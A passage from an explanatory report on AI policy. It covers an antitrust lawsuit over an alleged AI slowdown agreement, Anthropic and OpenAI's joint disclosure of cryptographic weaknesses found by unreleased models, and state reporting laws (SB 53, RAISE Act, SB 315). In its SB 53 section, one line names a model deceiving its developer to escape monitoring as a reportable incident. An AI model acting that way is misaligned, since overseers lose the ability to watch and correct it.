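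US antitrust law makes coordination harder because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for slower development was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

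Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, because companies with similar models may see the same dangers at the same time and independently decide to hold back. The suit could still discourage them from comparing internal test results, even though doing so might reveal that two systems had the same unrecognised ability. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might let companies share warnings about an ability without discussing release dates or how much computing power to use.

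### Warning rivals and governments

An example from cryptography shows what an early warning can achieve. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the two companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update cannot remove them. Newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

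The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. On 2 December, the government urged organisations to move to the newer encryption standards sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large technology companies supported the call, as ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own upgrades forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Defenders needed a warning to start this work early, and neither company could have protected the internet by quietly upgrading only its own systems.

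Short leads also strengthen the case for warning rivals. If a rival will gain the same ability within weeks, secrecy protects the first company's advantage only briefly. The rival may already have the ability without knowing it, and a warning would let it add safeguards before its users discover the ability. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI also said that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

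The main argument against announcing an ability is that the announcement helps others to imitate it. The news of OpenAI's Erdős result was enough for Anthropic's staff to find that Mythos could solve the problem too. OpenAI's October release could have helped rivals in a similar way. Its model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried, so a rival that knew which ones it had solved could skip the rest. If all the problems cost about the same to attempt, the rival could reproduce the results for less than a tenth of the cost, even without reading any of the proofs. Developers of open-weight models could benefit in the same way, and they can't add restrictions to a model that people have already downloaded.

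Anthropic and OpenAI tried to limit this risk by keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, restricting access to the findings, and strengthening safeguards against models helping with new attacks. The decision to withhold the methods is a central point of *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Keeping the methods secret gives only partial protection, because attackers now know that AI can find such weaknesses and that the newer standards don't share them. But the companies could hardly have persuaded the world to replace its encryption without revealing that it was flawed.

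Vague warnings can also cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting messages about encryption that unsettled financial markets before the joint statement. Telling the government first, as the companies did, gives officials time to prepare a clear public message. It also resembles the confidential reporting that reduced the risk in Ding's model. But a government may share such a report with its own intelligence agencies, and foreign rivals would receive no warning about abilities their own models might have.

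### What state laws make developers report

Three US states have passed laws on information about advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

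SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Discovering that a model has a new ability is not in itself an incident. The attack on HAWK and the two companies' cryptographic discoveries would probably not have counted, because the companies found weaknesses without using them to harm anyone.

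California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack or help with biological weapons.

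An internal model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks should therefore appear in a summary if its developer has assessed that risk. A large improvement in planning or mathematics doesn't have to appear unless the developer connects it with one of the listed dangers. An ability that nobody has recognised can't appear. Even a recognised ability could go unreported for three months, longer than most of the gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI.

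New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The shorter deadline means officials learn of incidents sooner, but it does not apply to a new ability that has not caused an incident.

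Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who examines how a company tests its internal models might find that the tests miss important abilities. But if an ability is equally likely to appear at any time of year, the next annual audit will be six months away on average, and a rival may have the same ability by then.
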